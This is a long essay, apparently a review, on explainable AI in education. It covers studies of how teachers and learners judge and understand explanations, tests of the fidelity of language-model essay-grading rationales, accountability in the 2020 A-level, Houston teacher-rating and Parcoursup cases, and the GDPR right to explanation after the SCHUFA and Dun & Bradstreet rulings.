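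There is little evidence for Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that educators trusted whatever matched their existing beliefs. Before seeing any explanation, the educators named the behaviours they thought most indicative of passing and failing, and only about 26% of those picks agreed with the explanation they later trusted. They may have been unable to judge the explanations. More generally, Pinto and Paquette argue that choosing a favourite explanation roughly measures plausibility, meaning how well it fits a person's intuition, but not fidelity or comprehension.

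Yet 18 of the 21 educators used the findings to suggest at least one way to improve a course, such as spreading problems more evenly or shortening the videos. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations are useful even when people doubt them. The result shows that a chart can prompt discussion about teaching, but nobody tried the ideas out, and an educator could have suggested shorter videos without any AI.

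*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance of AI* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 41 practising chemistry teachers assessed AI recommendations with several types of explanation. The teachers understood explanations based on knowledge of the subject better than explanations based on patterns in data, which is a good reason to write a teacher's explanation in terms of chemistry instead of importance scores. Understanding, trust and acceptance of the recommendations also rose together. These findings are weaker evidence that the explanations were good, because a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation would also raise trust and acceptance. Acceptance also depended on the teachers' views about teaching and on whether the software might reduce their workload.

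### What readers understand

A stricter measure of comprehension is to hide the model's output and ask the reader to predict it, which researchers call forward simulation. Baer and colleagues used it to test how much fidelity matters to readers. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked whether an AI would put each in class A or class B. A bump in one short stretch of the line meant A and a dip meant B. A heatmap, like those feature attribution tools produce, highlighted where to look. For a quarter of the participants, the highlight covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that stretch. Everyone had 20 practice lines with feedback and then 20 test lines without. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew exactly how accurate each explanation was.

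| Overlap with the right stretch | Average score on the test | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect explanations, many participants scored near the 50% expected from guessing, while others did very well, and barely a quarter could say what the AI was looking for. High fidelity therefore did not guarantee comprehension, but low fidelity almost ruled it out, since no one in the two lowest-fidelity groups scored above 75%. The result for 85% fidelity was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the small improvements in fidelity that developers often report as progress make any difference to readers.

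The lines meant nothing to the participants, all of whom had a degree. A teacher knows the students and might notice that a reason is absurd, or might use that knowledge to convince herself that a wrong reason is right. The choices educators made in Swamy and colleagues' study suggest that expertise does little to protect people from accepting wrong reasons.

Many studies skip such tests and ask people whether they understood. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the explanations tracked their test scores only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings are therefore least informative when an explanation is bad, which is when a school most needs to know. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had 128 people rate their understanding of charts about AI predictions, and their trust in them, with and without an explanation written by a language model. Ratings improved with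 the text, most of all in two scenarios about product quality. However, participants may have understood more or only felt that they did, which limits what anyone can conclude from the study. The text can also misdescribe the chart, adding to any errors in how the chart represents the model.

Letting people experiment may work better with children. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) cites research by Hitron and colleagues suggesting that middle-school pupils understand AI models better when they change the inputs and watch the outputs. A pupil could do this with the early warning formula by setting missed assignments to zero and seeing the risk fall from 80% to 48%.

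### Whether anyone decides better or learns more

Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical warning system that flags 80 students, of whom only 30 go on to fail. An explanation that improved a teacher's decisions would help her recognize more of the 50 false alarms without overlooking the 30 students who need help. If it only persuades her to act on all 80 warnings, it has increased her trust in the system without improving her judgement.

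Measuring this requires cases where the researchers know the right answer, as in the experiment described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants in each of five conditions see a language model's answers, judge whether each one is correct, and rate how much they trust the system. A bonus encourages careful judgement. The researchers can then count how often people accept a wrong answer. A school could do the same with last year's warnings by showing teachers the 80 flagged records, with explanations for only some of them, and counting how many of the 50 false alarms each group of teachers dismissed.

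The comparison group should also see how confident the model is. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations of individual predictions helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. Without that comparison, researchers would have credited the explanations with a benefit that a confidence score alone could provide. The survey also cites a review that found user studies often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

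Studies with learners have mostly measured outcomes such as trust and engagement rather than learning itself. According to *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, Ooge and colleagues found that visual explanations can raise high-school students' initial trust in a system that recommends exercises. Barria-Pineda and colleagues found that explanations made students engage more with recommended material, which led to higher success rates. Success rates are closer to a measure of learning than trust is, although success on practice material does not guarantee success in an exam. Szymanski and colleagues studied an AI that writes the incorrect options for multiple-choice questions, and found that teachers preferred their own expertise to the explanations when the AI performed badly. The teachers were right to do so, but a study that used trust as its measure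 of success would count this as a failure.

Trust is also a poor guide to what students do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared answers from human experts and from AI to questions such as "What is loop current?" They trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, partly because asking a person made them anxious about being judged. This is weak evidence about XAI, because the study was small and the answers explained engineering, not a model. But it suggests that a questionnaire about trust won't predict whether a student follows a recommendation.

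The newer experiments also did not measure whether an explanation helped a student learn more or pass a course. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues measured acceptance, Baer and colleagues measured predictions, and *Can AI Help Explain AI?* measured ratings.

### Reasons that language models write for grades

A language model that grades an essay can explain its grade in fluent prose, so its reasons do well on comprehension, but their fidelity is much harder to establish. Liu writes in *Explainable AI in STEM Education*, published by the testing organization ETS, that such systems can provide scores and feedback, but that educators, students and researchers struggle to understand how the AI reaches its decisions.

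A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before it, so reasons written after a grade cannot have influenced that grade. Reasons written before the grade can influence it, but they don't have to. For example, a polished style might lead the model both to give a high grade and to praise the argument, even if the argument made no difference to the grade.

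An exam body could test a model's reasons for a score by changing the essay. Suppose the model gives an essay's argument 16 out of 20 and credits a paragraph that answers an objection. The exam body deletes that paragraph and has the model grade the essay again. If the score stays at 16, the paragraph probably didn't raise the score. If the score falls, the essay may have become too short, so the exam body should also grade a version that is missing a different paragraph of the same length. Padi and colleagues use a comparison with random removal for the same purpose. Since a model can give the same essay different scores on different runs, a fair test needs many essays and several runs of each.

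The exam body could test for factors the comment leaves out by rewriting essays in another dialect while keeping the argument the same. Deleting what the comment mentions won't reveal these factors. If scores fell from 16 to 13 and the comments still discussed only the strength of the argument, they would leave out the cause of the drop. Where the model gives its reasons before the grade, the exam body can check them more directly by replacing the praise with criticism and letting the model continue from there. If the grade doesn't change, the stated reasons have little effect on it.

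When a student only wants to write a better essay, the comments are good if the next essay improves, even if those comments had nothing to do with the grade. The tests above are needed when a student appeals a grade over dialect.

### A unified framework, and whether practice has improved

Pinto and Paquette bring these tests together in a hierarchy of criteria. They argue that a useful explanation needs a minimum level of both faithfulness (also called fidelity) and intelligibility, which is close to what Bellas and colleagues call understandability. Faithfulness requires stability, and intelligibility requires plausibility. They also match the criteria to methods. Watching teachers use a dashboard can measure intelligibility but doesn't directly address faithfulness, while calculations without human readers are mainly suited to measuring stability. They argue that forward simulation measures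 both faithfulness and intelligibility.

Pinto and Paquette illustrate this with a neural network that detects "gaming the system", in which students exploit tutoring software to get past exercises without learning. Their questionnaire shows five consecutive student actions as a grid of coloured squares, next to the patterns the network has learned. Participants predict whether the network would flag the student, and in another task they pick the one change that would reverse its decision. But the squares have no meaningful labels, so people can succeed by matching patterns without understanding anything about the students. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge this and conclude that the task can't test plausibility and tests intelligibility only superficially.

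Forward simulation is also weaker evidence of fidelity than they suggest. A false explanation, such as the rule about three missed assignments, can let a reader predict every output correctly. A low score is just as ambiguous, since many of Baer and colleagues' participants did badly with perfect explanations. Fidelity needs a separate test that checks the explanation directly against the model, without relying on a reader's predictions.

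The plausibility requirement is harder to defend. A LIME explanation showed that a classifier was sorting posts about religion by words such as "Posting", and it was valuable because it was implausible. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. Developers who rejected implausible explanations would discard those that expose faults, and they might keep corrupted ones like the one the educators trusted. It would be safer to record plausibility without requiring it.

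Also in 2024, Gunasekara and Saarela's *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* examined ten reviews of educational research and found that none discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation. The omission is unsurprising in some of them, which were general reviews of methods for predicting performance, and in one that covered papers from 2002 to 2015, before LIME and SHAP existed. Gunasekara and Saarela recommend measuring fidelity and stability, and checking that explanations are equally good for different groups of students. An average could hide explanations that are accurate for most students but wrong for those who enrolled late.

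Practice has improved since the 2021 review, but mostly in individual studies. *The Review of Studies on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Educational Research*, which covers 35 studies from 2019 to 2024, still reports that transparency "is believed to increase trust". In 2026 Padi and colleagues wrote that tests of stability and fidelity remain limited in research on knowledge tracing, and that earlier studies like theirs generally report only a ranking of inputs. They ran both tests in their own study, but no teachers or students took part.

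## What accountability requires beyond an explanation

A student can receive an explanation that is faithful, stable and easy to follow, and still have the wrong grade. To get it changed, the student needs someone who must answer for the grade and someone else with the power to hold that person to account.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the actor is an exam board, the forum could be an appeals panel, a court, a school inspectorate or a parliamentary committee. Bovens doubts that interest groups and clients, which in education would include parents' associations and student unions, always qualify as forums, because they often have no way to pass judgement or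 impose consequences.

The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Bovens requires only that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the actor is just providing information.

This separates accountability from transparency, and the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines also list the two as separate requirements. A school that publishes its early warning formula has been transparent even if nobody reads it or the school ignores every letter about it. Accountability also differs from responsibility, since a teacher is responsible for marking fairly whether or not anyone asks about the marks. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and don't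 separate it from responsibility, which complicates drafting a European standard.

Legal liability is one possible consequence of being held to account. An agency head can resign after a scandal without being legally liable, and a company can pay compensation under a no-questions-asked guarantee without giving an account of what went wrong.

### England's A-level grades

In March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. He directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades based on teachers' assessments while avoiding excessive grade inflation. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers predicted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. Ofqual considered the predictions too generous, since they would have raised the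 share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Its model therefore used a school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment to predict how many of each grade the school would earn in a subject. The teachers' ranking then helped determine which student got which grade. For very small groups, the model gave more weight to the teachers' predictions.

When results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted (Research Professional News, 2020). Ofqual published the full method the same day. In July, its *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020) had offered schools a film and a factsheet but withheld the precise details because some schools could have used them to work out their results early. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that students would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Guide to GCSE results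 for England, 2020*, 2020).

Suppose a teacher predicted a B in chemistry for a student ranked ninth out of 20, and the model gave the school eight grades of B or above. The student gets a C. That explanation of the grade is short, complete and faithful to the model. It also implies the counterfactual that the student would have got a B if the teacher had ranked them one place higher or if previous students at the school had done better.

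But the student could not challenge the ranking. Ofqual explained in its letter that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge what a student would have achieved. Schools could appeal if someone had applied the process wrongly. Whittaker (2020) reported in *Exams 2020* that schools could also appeal if they had expected a very different pattern of grades from previous years. Students could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for many to take up their university places.

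In September 2020, Ofqual (2020) told MPs in a written statement that it had known the model would produce some anomalous grades, particularly for bright students at schools with weak past results. It put these at about 0.2% of grades and said it could not determine in advance which ones to change, so it relied on appeals to correct them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that human review of individual results before release had been limited.

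Individual students therefore lacked a forum that could question and judge their own grade. Accountability was much stronger at the national level. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) records that MPs questioned Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, and three of its officials on 2 September. BBC News's *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reported that the chief regulator, Sally Collier, had by then resigned over the affair.

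A better technical explanation would not have given students that forum. Taylor went further and argued that even a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had had no chance to show what they could do in an exam. He had an interest in playing down the algorithm's importance, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models. The accuracy figures also suggest that the design had limits. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a university place can depend on one grade.

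The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks more public discussion of the model's limitations and wider expert scrutiny might have helped. Bovens would class such discussion as consultation, because accountability comes after the conduct in question. Ofqual had consulted, and 89% of respondents supported its aims for the statistical adjustment, but people who accept a policy in general may still reject how it affects them.

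### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers partly on how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. SAS, a private company, calculated the ratings and kept its formula secret. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference was meaningless. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, which it defined by these scores.

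The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed one of their claims to proceed, that the district had denied them due process. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something like a protected job. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code. The district would not promptly correct even a proven mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

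On paper, these teachers had a much better forum than the A-level students did. Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, the right to cross-examine witnesses and a chance to address the school board. But the district could not explain its own evidence, and the company that could treated the necessary information as a trade secret, so no one at the hearing could answer a teacher's questions about it.

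A clearer explanation of the score would probably not have satisfied the Houston judge, who relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples had since been destroyed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. By the same reasoning, a teacher needed the data and the code to check the calculation of her score. A table dividing the score among her students might have helped her notice a student she had never taught, but it would not have let her check the calculation.

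Even then, she could have checked only that the company had followed its own method correctly. The judge considered separately whether the scores measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on that point because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". A fully published formula could have met the judge's objection and still rated teachers inaccurately.

The two sides settled in October 2017. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the national teachers' union AFT, adds that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

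### France's Parcoursup admissions

Parcoursup is France's national platform for undergraduate applications. When a non-selective course has too many applicants, a panel at the university examines the applications and the head of the university decides. The panel can use software, but the law forbids decisions based on an algorithm alone.

The student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for the algorithms it used and their source code. The university did not reply, and the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, dates the resulting implied refusal to 22 November 2018. Under a 2018 law, rejected applicants could ask for the criteria and academic reasons behind the decision on their own application, but nobody else had a right to see the detailed criteria a panel had applied.

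The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) accepted that keeping the panels' deliberations secret protects their independence. But the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man gives society the right "to ask a public official for an accounting of his administration". The Council therefore upheld the law on condition that universities publish their criteria, and state how far they used algorithms, once admissions are over. It did not order them to publish source code. The ruling gave some support to both UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020), which announced the end of opacity, and MESRI's *Parcoursup* (2020), a press release from the higher education ministry, which announced that the Council had confirmed the system's constitutionality.

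Before the ruling, rejected applicants could go to an administrative court, but unions and journalists had too little information to examine a university's admissions as a whole. Publication provides some of that information but doesn't oblige the university to answer questions about it, so by Bovens's definition the ruling provided only a prerequisite for accountability to the public.

A technical explanation would have shown a rejected applicant how the software ranked them, but not what the panel then did with the ranking. The Council chose to protect the panel's discussion. The published statement about algorithms gives some information about the panel's reliance on software, but only for the course or university as a whole.

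The Council also held that applicants could appeal effectively without full access to the algorithm, whereas the Houston judge thought a hearing was of little use without the means to check the score. One reason for the difference is that French applicants can get the academic reasons for their rejection, and the law requires people to assess their applications. The Houston district had also argued that its score was only one factor, but the judge did not believe this because he had seen the district's targets for removing teachers. The Council was reviewing the wording of a law and had no comparable evidence about how panels behave. If a panel with thousands of applications simply follows the software's ranking, its applicants are in much the same position as the Houston teachers.

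### Who answers for a wrong grade

In all three cases, several parties contributed to the result. Eynon, in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*, shows how this happens by following a machine-learning system from the choice of data to its use with students. Schools may supply records in which dyslexia is diagnosed more often in some social classes than in others. Developers choose an algorithm and decide what to do about unusual cases. Somebody then has to choose the probability at which a student counts as likely to fail. As a result, outsiders can't tell who did what, a difficulty Bovens calls "the problem of many hands".

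Each party can also point to another, often with some justification:

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training data | The school, for using the system on students it wasn't designed for |
| School or university | The choice of system and its settings | The developer, for keeping the model secret, or the teacher, for accepting its output |
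| Teacher | Whether to accept an output | The school, for requiring the system and leaving no time to check it |
| Exam body | The grading rules and the appeals process | The government, for its policy, or schools, for the data they supplied |

Taylor's statement about the A-level grades covers much of this list. The education secretary decided to use statistically adjusted grades. Ofqual could have refused but agreed, and it was entirely responsible for implementing the policy. It had consulted the exam boards and the teaching unions. Taylor concluded that the blame lay "with us collectively". Bovens is wary of collective accountability because it treats the person who gave an order and the person who processed the data alike. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommended always making clear the separate roles of the person who commissions a model, typically a minister, and the team that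 develops it.

Bellas and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility for transparency among developers, deployers and educators. Most of it falls to the developer, who should disclose information about the data and the model. Drawing on the EU AI Act, they say the deployer, such as a school, should explain to the people affected how the system was involved in a decision. Educators should be able to tell learners, parents and colleagues why they use a particular tool.

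In a hypothetical case, a college's essay grader gives 52 to an essay that deserves 68 because someone at the college loaded last year's marking rubric. A teacher confirms the grade. The developer has published accurate information about its model. The college tells the student that the software proposed the grade and a teacher approved it, and the teacher says she uses the software because students get their feedback sooner. All of them have carried out the duties above, but those duties are to inform and explain, not to find the cause of a mistake, so nobody has mentioned the rubric and the grade is still 52.

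The college is the best candidate for that job. Bovens describes corporate accountability, in which outsiders hold an organization to account without first establishing which of its members was at fault. Under this approach, the college would have to review the essay, correct the grade and then investigate. The student wouldn't need to know whether the rubric, the teacher or the model caused the error. Bovens thinks individual accountability is fairer for punishment, so the college could still deal separately with a teacher who approved 200 grades in ten minutes.

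This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, a college can find a fault in the model, such as marking down a dialect, only with the developer's cooperation or its own tests. Houston's school district had neither, so a college should secure the right to the information it needs before signing a contract. Second, each college may correct its own grades while the developer leaves the fault in place for hundreds of others. A regulator or a group of colleges would have to raise the fault with the developer.

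### Whether accountability needs an explanation

Some people think accountability requires an explanation of an AI system's output, while others think audits and appeals can be enough. The best argument for requiring an explanation is that a decision can be wrong even when its result is right. Suppose a university used a model that depended on race, like Wachter and colleagues' model of law students' grades, and rejected an applicant whose exam results were too low anyway. A fresh review of the application would confirm the rejection and miss the discrimination. The applicant would also have no reason to ask for a review without some idea of what had counted against them.

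Nobody can check a prediction that a student will fail next summer in the way a second examiner can re-mark an essay. By the time the result is known, the school has already acted on the prediction, and its help may have changed the result. A student who wants to dispute the prediction before then has to challenge the reasons or data behind it.

A forum can, however, often check a decision without knowing how a machine reached it. The air traffic controllers wanted to retest their samples, so they needed the samples more than an explanation of the chemistry. A second examiner can mark an essay without seeing the software's reasons, and may well mark it better that way. A bad explanation could mislead an appeals panel, as the corrupted ones misled some of the educators in Swamy and colleagues' study. An auditor can also find discrimination by submitting the same application twice with only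 the applicant's race changed.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "explanation" to mean both an account of what an institution did and an account of what a model computed. Bovens requires the actor to explain its own conduct. A college should be able to say why it bought the essay grader, how it tested it and which rubric it loaded, and without those answers an auditor would hardly know where to begin. Accountability always requires that kind of explanation, but it requires an explanation of what the model computed only when nobody can check the decision independently. A second examiner can usually check an essay grade. The Houston teachers needed the data and the code, and a student with an early warning needs at least the record and the main reasons for the score. The A-level students of 2020 were worse off, because they had written no exam for a second examiner to mark.

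## The right to an explanation under European data protection law

In the European Union, students can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, to ask why software flagged, graded or rejected them. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A school that buys an early warning system is normally the controller, and a company that runs the software on the school's instructions is a "processor". The school must therefore answer the student, even if only the company knows the formula. Lawyers argued for years about how much the school must explain.

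### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

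The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A solely automated decision can use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. A school's record of a dyslexia diagnosis would probably count as health data.

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people about such automated decision-making without waiting for them to ask, explain its significance and envisaged consequences, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the data come from the person, and Article 14 when they come from elsewhere, such as a previous school. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data. Article 12 requires clear and plain language, particularly for children.

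None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, listing "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create rights. Recital 71 also states that solely automated decisions should not concern a child, which would rule out many uses in schools if it were binding.

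### Whether these provisions add up to a right

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. This is roughly the difference between a global and a local explanation. For the early warning formula, the general explanation might be that the school estimates risk from missed assignments, quiz averages and enrolment dates.

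They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the general account. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but it ended up in a recital, which suggested that the legislators had deliberately kept it out of the binding text. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future.

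Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the recital hardly mattered, because Articles 13 to 15 already contained the right. They argued that information is meaningful only if it makes sense to the person who receives it, and that it should at least help that person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate a general account of how a system works from the reasons for a particular decision. For example, anyone with the complete early warning formula and a student's record can calculate that student's risk and see where it came from.

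This last argument works for a complete formula but not for a list of three inputs, because nobody could calculate anything from such a list. The dispute was therefore about how much detail "meaningful information" requires.

### SCHUFA and scores that count as decisions

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, first had to settle what counts as a decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

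Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. A score that lenders treated as a minor consideration might not qualify.

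The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. A company that sells admissions scores to universities could make the same argument as SCHUFA. After this judgment, if a university rejects nearly everyone below a certain score, the score is probably itself a decision, and applicants can ask the company for reasons. If the company is only the university's processor, applicants have to ask the university, which must get the reasons from the company.

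The judgment strengthened Article 22 in two other ways. The CJEU described the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organization can break it even if nobody has objected. It also held that a national law authorizing automated decisions must provide at least the three safeguards that apply to decisions based on a contract or consent.

The word "solely" in Article 22 remained a problem after the ruling. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls it a long-standing concern. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the judges did not have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article.

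### Dun & Bradstreet and what an explanation must contain

The court considered what an explanation must contain in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian mobile phone company refused the contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

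The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell CK more, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the company had infringed Article 15. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that she already had enough information. She went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her.

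The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Richard de la Tour (2024), the CJEU's advocate general in the case, reports in his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the expert also wanted details of at least 25 comparable profiles. CK could have used these to check whether the company was telling the truth.

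In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the applicant's data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The court based this standard partly on a comparison of the GDPR's language versions. The word for "meaningful" emphasizes usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version has a word for procedure and the Polish version has a word for principles.

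The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. It said that people need the information mainly to give their point of view and contest the decision, and that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges used recital 71 to support this reading of Article 15, which avoids the objection that a recital creates no rights. They concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

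Selbst and Powles were therefore right about the main point, since the general account that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi described is not enough. But the judgment confirms the right only for decisions covered by Article 22, and many decisions in education may fall outside it because they involve a teacher or an admissions panel.

The CJEU also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and the complexity of the process did not relieve the company of its duty to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, after the first two had denied that the right existed.

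Suppose a school used the early warning formula to make a decision covered by Article 22, such as automatically removing high-risk students from a course. The school could tell the student with the score of 0.80 that it had used their missed assignments, quiz average and enrolment date. It could add that their risk would have been 48% if they had missed no assignments and 71% if they had enrolled on time. Most students could understand this.

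However, the student could not use the same explanation to check the calculation. The Houston teachers needed data and code to find out whether their scores were correct. CK's expert wanted her to have something similar, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. The words "actually applied" do require fidelity, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the good score it sent CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. But CK noticed a problem only because that score contradicted the phone company's decision.

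The fidelity requirement could be hard to meet with essay graders built on language models. If a model writes its reasons after choosing a grade, those reasons cannot have influenced the grade, so a college that sent a student only those reasons would probably not have described the procedure actually applied.

Enforcing the right can also be slow. The CJEU ruled in CK's case in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court found in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to a court in Vienna. A student who needs a grade corrected before a university deadline would usually do better with the college's own appeals process.

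### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also refused to disclose more, saying that its algorithm was a trade secret. Austrian courts generally accept that such algorithms are trade secrets, according to Richard de la Tour, and Austrian law as a rule denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The early warning company's four numbers could meet that definition.

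The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interests against the controller's and decides how much the person can see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the 25 comparable profiles would have. The judges repeated the GDPR's warning that protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

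This gives a student more than the Houston teachers had, because an independent authority or court gets to see the secret. But the Vienna court had already noted that the person affected may still not get the details they need to check the decision. They then depend on the authority or court to check it, which takes time and expertise. At least a software supplier can't avoid an investigation by saying it is only the school's processor, since the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from processors too.

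Many explanations won't raise the problem at all, because the CJEU does not require the formula and a single counterfactual doesn't reveal it.

### An essay grade that a teacher confirms

Suppose a college's software gives 52 to an essay that deserves 68 because someone loaded last year's rubric, and a teacher confirms the grade. The student's rights depend on what the grade is for and what the teacher did before confirming it.

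The grade must have significant effects. This requirement almost certainly includes a grade that determines whether the student gets a degree and excludes one on a practice essay.

The decision must also be solely automated. In guidelines from 2018, which the CJEU cites in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. A teacher who approves 200 automated grades in ten minutes has not reviewed them in this sense. If she reads each essay, forms her own view and can change the grade, the decision is hers and Article 22 doesn't apply.

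The law is unclear when a teacher reads every essay but nearly always keeps the software's grade. On one reading of SCHUFA, the proposed grade is already a decision because she draws strongly on it. On another, that reasoning was meant for cases where one organization produces the score and another acts on it. Here the college holds the score and employs the teacher, so there is no gap in legal protection to fill, and her reading of the essays would be enough to make the decision human. Neither judgment settles which reading is correct. Her frequent agreement with the software doesn't show that she relies on it, because a careful teacher will often agree with an accurate grader anyway.

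| What happened | Does Article 22 apply? | What the student can obtain under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The software set a final grade alone | Yes | Their data and an explanation of how the software reached the grade |
| The teacher approved final grades without reading the essays | Almost certainly | Their data and an explanation of how the software reached the grade |
| The teacher read the essays but nearly always kept the software's grade | Unsettled | Their data, and possibly an explanation |
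| The teacher marked the essay herself and used the software as a check | No | Their data |
| The essay was for practice only | Almost certainly not | Their data |

The college must be able to show which of these happened, because the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply, a duty it calls "accountability". The forum, in Bovens's sense, could be the data protection authority or a court.

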